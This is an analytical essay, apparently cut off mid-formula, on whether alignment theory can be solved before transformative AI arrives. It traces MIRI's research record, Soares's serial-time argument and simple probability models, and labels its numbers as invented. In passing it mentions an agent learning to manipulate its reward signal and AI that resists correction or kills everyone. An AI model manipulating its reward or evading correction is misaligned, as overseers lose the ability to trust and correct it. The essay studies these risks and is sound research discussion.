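# Solvable, but in time? The dispute over alignment theory and the arrival of transformative AI

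## Two claims: solvable, and solvable in time

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably act as people intend, including systems more capable than the people who built them. Some researchers hold that its deepest problems are solvable. It is a separate claim that someone will solve them before AI becomes powerful enough to make a failure irreversible. A solution that came in time would show that the problems were solvable, but someone can believe they are solvable and still expect the solution to come too late.

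Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic people in the field, explicitly separates the two claims. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that he was not calling anything impossible in principle. He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that actually work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared those ideas to the ReLU, an activation function (the small non-linear step inside each artificial neuron). For decades most neural networks used the sigmoid, which transmits training signals very poorly through many layers. The ReLU works much better and is just max(x, 0), yet the field took decades to find and adopt it. Yudkowsky's pessimism is about not having the textbook by the deadline and having to get things right on the first dangerous attempt,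 so even a good argument that alignment is solvable doesn't answer it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky and two co-founders started it in 2000, under a different name, to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, he realised within about three years that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute changed course. From 2013 it concentrated on what is now called agent foundations, the search for mathematical theories of minds and agents, where an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Most of this research now happens elsewhere, including at Resolution, a nonprofit launched in June 2026 to work on aligning superintelligence. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen says the motivation is that AI researchers, unlike engineers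 in most fields, can't reason precisely about situations nobody has yet seen and design for them.

The deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world's course. Some writers place the deadline at AGI, general AI at roughly human level, and others at ASI, superintelligence well beyond that level. The gap between the two could be years or very short, so it matters which one a forecast is about.

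### Two examples of a foundational problem

A foundational alignment problem is a question about minds, goals or concepts that some researchers think needs an answer before anyone can align a superhuman AI with justified confidence.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask how an agent should reason about a world that contains it. They contrast two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. The standard mathematical theories of rational action describe agents like him. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She is smaller than that world, so she can't store an accurate model of it, and her own choice is one of the facts about it that she might predict.

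This problem breaks concrete algorithms. Suppose an agent may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, wants only money, and knows its own source code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5 I get x, and if I take the 10 I get y". If it finds one where x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Consider the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If a proof of that existed, the agent would find it and take the 5. The part about the 5 would then be true. The part about the 10 would also be true, because the agent did not take the 10, and in logic a false premise implies anything. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, if a system can prove that a proof of P would imply P, then it can prove P. The statement therefore has a proof, and an agent with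 enough time to search takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the agent lacks a sound way to reason about what would happen if it acted differently when it can predict what it will do.

The other example concerns goals, which programmers state in concepts that a capable agent may later replace with better ones. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on how atoms move. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new picture of the world may not refer to atoms at all, so it is unclear what its goal now means. One solution is to define the goal purely in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, since those stay the same. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care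 about changes in the world, and a reward signal is a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate.

De Blanc proposed translating between the agent's old and new models. He looked for a mapping from states of the new model to probabilities over states of the old one, chosen so that each model could predict the other's behaviour as closely as possible, and then used it to score the new states by the old goal. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best mapping from ten runs sent the ends to the ends and split the middle place about evenly between the two old interior places, so the agent still headed for the right-hand end, which is the intuitive answer. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and as computationally intractable for large models.

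The corridor example illustrates why the dispute exists. Someone took a vague question, made it precise and got a sensible answer in a tiny case, which is some reason to think the problem is solvable. But no one knows how many years it would take to get from a five-place corridor to a goal that mentions people.

### Solvable by whom?

"Solvable" can mean that a solution exists in principle, that people could find it with their present abilities, or that the field at its present size will find it. People who seem to disagree about the problem are often using the word in different senses.

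Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's best-known writers, call aligning superintelligence "likely solvable in principle" but far beyond today's researchers on the first critical try, meaning the first time anyone runs an AI capable enough that a mistake kills everyone. They write this in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In another part, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare today's researchers with alchemists, who reliably mistook the feeling of understanding for understanding. This is why they are interested in human intelligence amplification, which means raising human cognitive ability, for example by genetic means. But they think even a large number of enhanced researchers would need years or decades.

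The field's small size weakens the pessimists' evidence. When MIRI (2024) announced that it thought the field very unlikely to make progress quickly enough, a commenter replied that people might solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, without any enhancement. By the commenter's rough count, only 10 to 20 people had ever formed original lines of attack, and many of them shared the same background assumptions. A field can look stuck because everyone in it has the same wrong concept. Physicists of the late 1800s spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and Lorentz and Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step. Slow progress by a dozen or so like-minded people therefore seems to be weak evidence about what humans in general can do. It is better evidence about what the existing field will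 do in the next few years, which is what matters if the deadline is close.

Some researchers think people don't need to solve the foundational problems first, or perhaps at all. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued that people only need to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research and that they trust to do it. If humans could work out how to align superintelligence, that model could too, and it would do so in their place. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, goes further and argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. It also argues that an "AI scientist" will not solve safety, so Barak and Leike have incompatible reasons for thinking that people don't need to solve the foundational problems first.

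| Position | Nearest holder | What the holder would do |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable in time | The commenter on MIRI's update, who thinks it possible within ten years | Put more people on the problem, with less similar assumptions |
| Solvable, but too late | MIRI | Seek an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI |
| Not solvable by people as they are | Yudkowsky and Soares | Halt AI development, and invest in making people smarter |
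| Not needed from humans first | Leike | Build a trusted AI alignment researcher |
| Not needed for survival | Barak | Put detection ahead of prevention |

A person can belong in more than one row, and Yudkowsky belongs in two. Gillen thinks his own team's work is unlikely to be very useful if ASI comes soon, but he is doing it in case there is more time. His employer, Resolution, says it is unclear whether alignment will be ready on the same timescale as ASI, and describes its programme as a set of bets, all of which could fail.

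### The question as a probability

Let S be the date when someone solves the foundational problems and A the date when transformative AI arrives. Both dates are uncertain, and the dispute is over P(S before A), the probability that S comes first.

The date S depends on what counts as a solution, and a lower bar makes it earlier. Yudkowsky's bar in 2022 was low. He would accept a powerful AGI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, so his pessimism can't come from demanding perfection. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, sets aside both minimal standards of roughly that kind and the demand for an AI that people could trust with arbitrary power. The date A depends on whether it marks the arrival of AGI or ASI, and choosing ASI gives researchers longer.

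The simplest model gives each event a constant rate. Say solutions arrive at rate s per year and transformative AI at rate a per year, independently. For the solution to come first at time t, AI must not have arrived by then, which has probability e^(−at), and the solution must come at that moment, which has density s·e^(−st). Adding up over all t gives

P(S before A) = s / (s + a).

If s is 5% a year and a is 20% a year (both invented numbers), then P = 0.05 / 0.25 = 20%. In this model, if research could continue indefinitely, a solution would be certain eventually, and the chance of having one within a century would be above 99%. So somebody could be right to be nearly certain that the problem is solvable, even though the chance of solving it in time is only 20%.

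If AI makes theoretical work five times faster, the rate s rises to 25%, and P = 0.25 / 0.45 = 56%. But the same AI probably speeds up AI research too. If it also doubles the yearly chance of arrival, to 40%, then P = 0.25 / 0.65 = 38%. If it sped up both by a factor of five, P would be back at 20%. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so AI's help with alignment research raises P only if it speeds up that research by more than it speeds up the arrival of transformative AI. Slowing AI down also improves the ratio. Halving the original rate of arrival, with no help to theory, raises P from 20% to 33%.

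People disagree widely about that ratio. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in mid-2026 that theory may be easier to automate than experimental work because machines can check proofs. John Wentworth, in *The Plan* (2025), expects to hand some work to AI if time is short but to remain limited mostly by human understanding, since someone has to tell real progress from slop, output that only looks like good research. On his view, a factor of five looks optimistic. The ratio also depends on capabilities, which Leike warns might improve much more rapidly as AI automates more research, leaving little time. Barak argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the rising stakes.

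The 20% arrival rate is not unreasonable. It puts the median arrival about three and a half years out, and Irving's single most likely figure for superintelligence was two to three years, though he allowed that it could be ten. In a poll that most MIRI researchers answered in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years. A constant rate with that median is a bit under 8% a year, which would raise P from 20% to 39%. The 5% has no comparable forecast behind it, and most of the argument about alignment theory is in effect about what that number should be.

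The model's constant rates also imply that a solution could come tomorrow, but research may need some minimum number of years however many people do it. The model ignores the link between the two dates, which aren't independent because an insight into how minds work could help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI. It also leaves out adoption. A solution protects nobody until the companies training the most powerful systems use it, which takes time and may require them to give something up.

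The most serious omission is that S is meant to be the date of a correct solution, but researchers might not be able to tell whether a solution is correct. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that a hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough. They think three hundred years without being able to test anything on a real superintelligence would very likely end in agreement on a wrong answer. They cite the precedent of astronomy, where scholars agreed that the Sun circles the Earth until Galileo's telescope revealed the moons of Jupiter. The equivalent correction in alignment would be a superintelligence that kills everyone. Weaker AI systems do provide some evidence along the way, but even a milder version of this argument changes the arithmetic. If half of the solutions that researchers trusted turned out to be wrong,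 the 56% above would drop to 28%. A later A would still raise that figure, but never past 50% unless the extra years also brought better ways of checking.

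## 2013 to 2020: MIRI's programme and its pace

MIRI's own record is the obvious place to look for evidence about s, the yearly rate at which solutions arrive. In early 2013 MIRI cut back its public outreach and made mathematical research its main work. That October three outsiders, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, questioned its leaders about their strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the mission was to "just go do it". MIRI would gather people who could map the theoretical problems between the present and a safe AI, and find the money to pay them.

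Yudkowsky expected getting the AI's goals right to be only about a tenth of the work. The rest would be building the AI so that those goals kept working as it rewrote itself. This helps explain why so much of MIRI's mathematics was about agents that reason about themselves. The plan also assumed that whoever built AGI would design it for safety from the start. Jacob Steinhardt, another of the outsiders, doubted this was necessary and thought enough technical work would let people add safety later. Yudkowsky thought this was too optimistic to rely on.

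MIRI planned as if it probably had decades. In May 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, argued in *When Will AI Be Created?* that nobody should be 70% confident that AI would arrive within 30 years, or 70% confident that it would take more than 100. In *2017 Updates and Strategy*, MIRI reported that its researchers thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier, but their combined estimate still included a medium-to-high probability that AGI would not arrive by then.

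### From philosophy to mathematics to engineering

In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) divided its open questions into "math problems", which somebody could already state precisely, and "philosophy problems", which nobody could. One philosophy problem was what people would want if they knew more and thought better. MIRI hoped that all such problems would eventually become mathematical, as the idea of information did when Claude Shannon defined it in 1948.

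MIRI's *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, from November 2013, uses causality to illustrate how a problem moves through these three stages. Philosophers argued for centuries about how anyone could learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others proved that people can sometimes infer causes from data without running an experiment, and engineers then wrote software that does this in seconds. The step from philosophy to mathematics took nearly all of the time.

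That step is slow partly because it is hard to know when it is finished. Someone trying to prove a stated theorem knows what would count as success, but a definition may leave out part of the original idea, and a proof about the definition won't reveal the omission. MIRI's example was Solomonoff induction, a 1960s method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis and favours the simpler ones. MIRI thought it fell short of solving the problem of induction for fairly subtle reasons, although some sophisticated thinkers said it had succeeded. MIRI also thought that a mistake of this kind could be fatal in the first self-improving AGI.

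MIRI also found it hard to buy philosophical progress, because few people could do the work well. A mathematician, however, could quickly start work on a precisely stated problem. When MIRI posted a draft of one result, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on it within hours. MIRI therefore chose to start with questions that were already mathematical, so its early output is probably too optimistic a guide to how fast work on the vaguer ones would go.

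### The agenda and the people

MIRI's programme was small. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI ended that year with five full-time staff, and only one of them, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Much of the work happened at five workshops, most of them a week long, which 35 different researchers attended. MIRI estimated that it had produced about as much public research in 2013 as in the previous thirteen years combined. It published its first technical agenda in 2014. Its total budget for 2015 was $1.65 million. In 2016 it put half of its team on a second agenda, about advanced machine learning systems.

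MIRI forecast its own progress and then scored it on a scale from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). The table gives the scores from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), with the forecasts in brackets.

| Area | What it asks | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalised induction | How to assign probabilities to unproved statements, and how to learn about a world that contains the learner | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) |
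| Decision theory | How an agent should work out what would happen if it acted differently | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 (3) |
| Vingean reflection | How an agent can trust a successor smarter than itself | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| Error tolerance | How to build an AI that lets people correct mistakes in its design | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 2 (1) |
| Value specification | How to give an AI the right goals | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 (1) |

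Eight of the fifteen forecasts were exactly right, and the misses went in both directions, so MIRI wasn't simply overoptimistic. But the two areas that bear most directly on whether an AI does what people want, error tolerance and value specification, never scored above 2. The scores also can't be turned into an estimate of s, because they rate the biggest result of each year, and a 5 could mean covering half the remaining distance or a hundredth of it.

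### Logical induction

The best-known result of these years is a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or disproved. Ordinary probability theory can't do this. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. So a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation. This difficulty was known by 1950.

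*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A probability of 50% means the reasoner will buy or sell that share at 50 cents. Every day a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, the reasoner posts new prices, and traders try to profit from mistakes in those prices. A trader is any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning roughly that the computing time doesn't grow too fast as the days go by. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

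Suppose the reasoner looks at one program after another, and each time prices "this program outputs 3" and "this program outputs 4" at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20. It will owe at most $1, because no program can do both, so it gains at least 20 cents each time. If it lets old bets settle before placing new ones, its risk stays limited while its profits grow without limit. A logical inductor therefore has to stop making this mistake, and it often stops long before it could run the programs.

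The same argument applies to statistical patterns. If the reasoner always priced "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents, a trader could sell a share for each digit and pay out a dollar about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents per share. So the price has to settle near 10 cents, as long as no quick method predicts the digits.

The main theorem is that a computable algorithm meets this criterion. Each day, the algorithm considers more possible traders and finds prices at which their combined trades can gain almost nothing. Many other good properties follow. In the limit, every provable sentence gets probability 1 and every disprovable one gets 0. The algorithm also handles sentences about itself, such as "My probability for this sentence will be below 50% on day n", which looks paradoxical because any settled answer would be wrong. Its price for this sentence goes very close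 to 50 cents and moves to either side in a way that no quick method can predict.

Garrabrant and colleagues called this a "partial solution" and "ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions are worth working on. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so it could be badly wrong about a statement that matters to someone for a very long time.

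How long the result took depends on when one starts counting. MIRI held a workshop on closely related questions in July 2013, and the five-author paper came out in September 2016. But in the announcement, MIRI's *New paper* (2016), Soares wrote that Garrabrant had been trying to solve an open problem that MIRI had described only about six months before. By then the team had turned "reasoning well about mathematics" into two precise demands: learn logical patterns, like the one about program outputs, and learn statistical patterns, like the one about digits. Simple algorithms could meet either demand, but the team was surprised that those for the first seemed incompatible with those for the second. Once the question had that form, Garrabrant answered it within months. This fits MIRI's view that finding the right question takes most of the time, though it is a single case and one of the programme's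 best.

MIRI hoped that the framework would also help with counterfactual reasoning, which is where the agent choosing between $5 and $10 goes wrong, but it did not settle that problem. Soares wrote two years later that the framework was "not a full answer" even on its own subject. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to how an agent could estimate what another program will do before it has a proof.

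Work on the tiling agents problem went less well. An agent that builds a successor needs some reason to trust it. If both reason by proof from the same axioms, the agent would want to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that could prove this for every statement could prove every statement, including false ones. An agent can safely approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation is weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on this obstacle in 2009 and published a draft about it in 2013. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares reported that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version and that a paper would be out soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming in its fundraising post that year, and the write-ups it highlighted at the end of 2020 did not include it, so outsiders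 had no way to check the solution.

### The 2017 change of direction

In 2017 MIRI began a new programme and kept most of the details private, partly because insights into how minds work might also speed up AI development. Developers train modern neural networks by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to reduce the network's errors and can produce a system that nobody understands. In the 2018 update Soares, by then executive director, wrote that MIRI wanted an alternative foundation for AI, designed from the outset so that people could understand and direct what the system was doing. The work involved writing a lot of software, so MIRI expected it to speed up with more staff. Until then, Soares wrote, MIRI had only known how to go faster by hiring a rather unusual kind of mathematician. In its fundraiser MIRI (2017) planned to add about ten research staff in two years, mostly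 engineers.

Soares thought it "very possible" that the team would resolve enough of the confusion before anyone built AGI. He also wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the non-public search for an alternative to gradient descent had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. This judgement did not cover agent foundations, which had continued alongside the search. The same update picked out two new theoretical frameworks as the year's most interesting public work: Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which don't take the boundary between an agent and its environment as given, and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, for reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI reported that the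 agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022.

Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory, and he still had some hope for the theory. He stopped partly because the work was going too slowly, given how soon AGI might come, and he thought the time was better spent looking for something else. That is a judgement about P(S before A), and someone could accept it while believing that the same project would have worked with another thirty years.

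### How much seven years can show

If a team of MIRI's size had a constant chance s per year of solving the foundational problems, the probability of no solution in seven years would be e^(−7s). That is 3% if s is 50%, 25% if it is 20%, 70% if it is 5%, and 93% if it is 1%. Seven years without a solution are therefore strong evidence against the idea that such a team was close to finishing, but they barely distinguish 5% from 1%. They are also weak evidence about solvability. Someone who started at even odds between "unsolvable" and "solvable at 5% a year" would be only 59% confident afterwards that the problems are unsolvable.

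Garrabrant has divided MIRI's work on agent foundations into three eras: Yudkowsky's, up to 2013; Benya Fallenstein's, from 2014 to 2016; and his own, from 2017. Almost all of the researchers changed from one era to the next. He estimated that, over about a decade, an average of roughly four researchers had visible output at any one time, which makes some 40 researcher-years.

Garrabrant gave these figures in a discussion with John Wentworth, who argued that MIRI's slow progress was not strong evidence that the field is hard. Wentworth thought MIRI had spent most of its history on special puzzles such as self-reference rather than on a general theory of agents. Garrabrant thought the two targets were close enough that Wentworth should count MIRI's record as half as many years of work on Wentworth's own problem, though even that should not change his estimate much. This seems right, since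 at a 5% chance of a solution each year, the chance of going three and a half years without one is 84%.

Counting only complete solutions leaves out partial progress, which can take a long time to turn out to be useful. In 2013 Patrick LaVictoire and others at a MIRI workshop worked on programs that read each other's code and cooperate if they can prove that the other will. People still build on that idea. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) settles several open problems about such programs, with every proof checked by computer. In the discussion of a 2025 MIRI fundraising post, one employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time". The same employee thought that a big research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

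The people closest to MIRI's 2017 programme expected it to last, but within about two years its leaders had given up on it as their main project. This is better evidence about how well insiders forecast progress than about how hard alignment theory is. It is a reason to distrust their confidence about how near a theory is, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic.

The record cannot show whether more people would have helped. The agent foundations team stayed at a handful of researchers, so there is no larger team to compare it with. MIRI's spending rose after the change of direction, from about $1.9 million in 2017 to over $7.4 million in 2020, though some of the later money paid for moving staff during the pandemic. The extra spending did not produce the progress MIRI wanted. But Soares could not rule out that the underlying theory was wrong, in which case no number of engineers would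 have saved the project.

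## 2022 to 2023: the argument that theory needs serial time

In two short essays, from July 2022 and February 2023, Soares argued that extra people would speed up alignment theory much less than one might hope. Both essays are about serial time, the calendar time that research needs because its steps must follow one another, however many people work on it.

### Twenty-five years, whatever the headcount

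In Soares's toy model, aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could do them all in five years. More realistically, he wrote, it might take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half of the time, which also comes to 900. The other 100 person-years form four pieces that take 25 years each, and nobody can finish any of them sooner.

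The four long pieces can be done in parallel, so the whole job takes 25 years if they all start today. Forty people can finish it in that time if four take the long pieces and the other 36 each do five short ones in a row. A million people would also need 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, the work can be finished a year before it arrives. If AGI is 24 years away, the million people will have done 996 of the 1,000 person-years by then, but finished none of the four long pieces.

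Soares used the model to argue against a defence he often heard from researchers, that their work advances alignment more than it advances AI capabilities. In the model, a project could complete all 900 person-years of divisible work and still turn success into failure by bringing AGI forward from 26 years away to 24. The divisible work could have been finished within 26 years anyway, but 24 years is too short for the work that can't be divided. Soares concluded that most research of this kind does more harm than good.

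His actual view was less tidy than the model, with work falling along a range from divisible to serial. He put work that mostly involves observing how AI systems behave near the divisible end, since many people can make observations at once. He placed work that needs the right concepts for thinking about minds at the serial end. He read the history of mathematics and physics as showing that a field often builds on subtly bad concepts until a new generation knows enough to see what is wrong with them and is young enough to replace them. If alignment needs three rounds of that, he thought five years would not be enough, however important the field had become by then, and even 25 years seemed fast to him.

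Soares gave the same answer to people who expect alignment to get easier once there is an almost-human AI and the best scientists want to study it. He expected a handful of years at most between the first rudimentary AGI and the point of no return. A rush of talent would add many researcher-years of work to that period without making it longer.

He made an exception for some agent foundations research. It might speed up AI too, but he thought its contribution to alignment was serial, and that the people doing it were unlikely to publish results that beat the state of the art. This exception is in some tension with his later *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, which argued that a "science of AI" would probably make AI more powerful long before it let anyone solve alignment. A mathematical theory of minds would presumably be part of such a science.

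The conclusion about harm depends on an assumption about how AGI gets built, which the toy model leaves out. Building AGI is also a research project with divisible and serial parts, and a commenter asked Soares whether he had a similar model for it. If AGI depended on a few long serial pieces, research that advanced only the divisible parts of both projects would hardly bring it closer. So the argument works best if AGI needs few or no fundamentally new insights, which the commenter suspected was Soares's view. Another commenter found the argument persuasive only if success means a comprehensive theory. If a rough craft of alignment is good enough for AIs about as capable as people, those AIs could help improve the craft before more capable ones arrive, and nobody would have to wait for a 25-year piece.

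### The argument in 2013

The idea was nine years old by 2022. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that the most likely reason for not getting friendly AI, his term at the time for aligned AI, was the "total serial research depth" of the theory it required. He thought people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many separate pieces, and that faster computers would help those people more than the theorists working on friendly AI. Slow economic growth therefore seemed like good news, and he would have preferred a deadline of 2055 to one of 2035.

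Wei Dai, a computer scientist, illustrated this with numbers in the discussion. In his example, unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and gets 10 a year, while friendly AI takes 2,000 units and gets 1 a year. With no economic growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5% a year, it arrives in about 35. Friendly AI gets a tenth as much work as its rival in either case, so it has had 100 units by the time unfriendly AI arrives. Growth doesn't change that total, but it leaves 65 fewer years to do the work, which matters a great deal if some of the work is serial.

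Paul Christiano, who later led his own alignment research programme, didn't believe that economic growth mattered in this way. He listed five claims that would all have to be true, including that the theory's main difficulty was its serial depth. He gave none of them better than even odds, and put the chance of all five at less than 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable by breaking one route to it into a long list of conditions. He put the odds that friendly AI contains insight-heavy problems of this kind at between 2:1 and 4:1, but called this claim the main weak point of the case.

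The objection that has held up best came from Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI. In *Economic growth and parallelization of work*, she argued that growth makes work less parallel. If better tools let each researcher do more in a career, one person can do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, each starting off ignorant. For that person, growth is like having more time. So it matters a lot whether a new technology adds researchers or makes each one faster, because only making them faster shortens a 25-year piece of serial work.

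In 2020 the forum question *Is AI safety research less parallelizable than AI research* asked for an article explaining the idea that safety work is harder to divide among people working at the same time. Replies cited Yudkowsky's 2013 post for the idea and a podcast interview with Christiano against it. In 2022 Soares gave the argument a clear model, but its numbers were invented.

### Researchers who don't stack

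In 2023 Soares gave another reason to think that a large part of the work is serial. He wrote that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many highly skilled people would finish in about a quarter of the time. Instead, he saw each newcomer with enough vision to lead research go off in a new direction. By his account, Yudkowsky and Christiano had no synergy, John Wentworth didn't really speed up either of them, and Vanessa Kosoy's work didn't overlap with that of anyone else on his list. Leaders occasionally found one or two people who saw things the same way, and he thought that with such partners and good support staff, a leading researcher might go about twice as fast.

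He had tried several ways of getting people who could each lead research to work in the same direction, and had failed. He didn't think anyone was doing anything wrong. The range of possible approaches is huge, few people have an intuition that leads anywhere promising, and two who do are unlikely to have the same one. But if every approach would work after 30 years of study, the solution would arrive 30 years after the first person started, and people who started later wouldn't bring that date forward.

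His failed attempts are fairly weak evidence. One commenter with experience in academia guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers have similar enough views of a new problem, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive. Ten researchers form 45 pairs, and at those odds there is an 80% to 96% chance that no pair matches, so a field of ten would probably look just as Soares described. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs, which should include about 5 to 25 matches. On this guess, stacking becomes much easier as the field grows, if people can find each other.

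Other commenters blamed the field's habits and its management. One noted that academic researchers have to build on earlier work to get published, whereas alignment researchers seem to prefer inventing their own formalisms, which is more fun and wins more approval online. Another pointed out that good mathematicians aren't usually good managers, so a few failed attempts to coordinate people are unsurprising. If either explanation is right, someone else might succeed, and Resolution's large new team is now in effect testing this.

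### How much do more attempts help?

Adding researchers can help even if their efforts never stack. Soares's model, in which every path takes 30 years, is an extreme case, and he said that real paths have different lengths. A commenter proposed the opposite extreme, in which each path has the same chance of success every year and takes 30 years on average. With n paths, the first success then takes 30/n years on average, the same as if everyone worked together on one project.

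The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose each path needs at least 15 years, plus a random extra time that averages 15 years and has the same chance of ending in each year it continues. With n paths, the expected wait for the first success is 15 + 15/n years, because adding paths shortens the extra time, as in the commenter's model, but not the minimum. The wait is 30 years for one path, 18 for five and 16 for fifteen, so the first four additional paths save twelve years and the next ten save only two.

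This still assumes that every path eventually works, and most research directions don't. If each instead has a 5% chance of ever working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n works is 1 − 0.95^n, which is 40% for ten paths and 92% for fifty. The table combines the two models, and all the inputs are invented.

| Independent paths | Expected wait if every path works | Chance that one ever works, at 5% each | Chance that one has worked by year 20 | Chance that one has worked by year 30 |
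|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | 18 years | 23% | 7% | 15% |
| 10 | 16.5 years | 40% | 13% | 27% |
| 15 | 16 years | 54% | 19% | 38% |
| 50 | 15.3 years | 92% | 51% | 80% |

Going from ten paths to fifty brings the expected date forward by about a year if they all work. If most of them fail, it more than doubles the chance that at least one works. So Soares seems right that more people would barely hasten a solution, but that is a poor reason not to recruit them unless the deadline falls within the first 15 years. In that case the chance of success by the deadline would be zero with either one path or fifty.

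The 92% depends heavily on the paths being independent. If there is a 50% chance that the whole field shares a wrong assumption that dooms every path, and each path otherwise has a 10% chance of success, then each path's overall chance is still 5%. But the chance that at least one of fifty paths succeeds falls to about 50%, and another thousand paths would add almost nothing. One commenter said that most people he talked to had their own research intuitions but thought they had to fit someone else's idea of alignment research to get paid, and he believed they were usually right. If so, funding more researchers would add less variety than their number suggests.

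More attempts also produce more wrong answers. If each of fifty paths has a 5% chance of producing a correct solution and a 10% chance of producing a wrong one that convinces people, researchers can expect two or three correct solutions and five convincing mistakes, and adding paths doesn't improve that ratio.

A different argument for more attempts is that a few of them might be far better than the rest. Adult heights cluster around the average, so the tallest person in a group of forty isn't much taller than the tallest in a group of ten. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of wealth, extreme values are common enough that the largest keeps growing as the sample does. In a worked example from San José State University, the expected maximum of one such distribution grows almost in proportion to the sample size. By the standard formula for that distribution, four times as many attempts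 make the best one roughly three times as good. A commenter on Soares's essay simulated the same effect and thought it might apply to research. But he added that Soares's point still holds if each attempt needs a minimum time to succeed, since even a very good idea would take its 15 years.

In a separate discussion, people suggested ways to split up theoretical work that looks inherently serial, which might shorten those 15 years. Most of the ideas would make one person faster by taking over their chores, giving them expert tutors in whatever mathematics they need, and having assistants track down answers. Another idea was to set up a hundred or a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine-learning theorist and a manager, and hope that 1% of them succeed. Another participant liked this but thought it didn't quite answer the question, because it means running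 more serial projects in parallel.

The more modest suggestions may be more useful than they seem. If good support can double a leading researcher's speed, as Soares thought possible, a single path that is sure to work would take 15 years on average instead of 30. Pursuing an unlimited number of such paths in parallel without that support would also take 15 years.

### What a minimum does to the odds

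The simplest model of the race, with solutions arriving at 5% a year and transformative AI at 20%, gave a 20% chance that a solution came first. Suppose now that no solution can arrive for m years, and that the rate after that is s, as before. AI must first stay away for m years, which has probability e^(−am), and then the original race begins:

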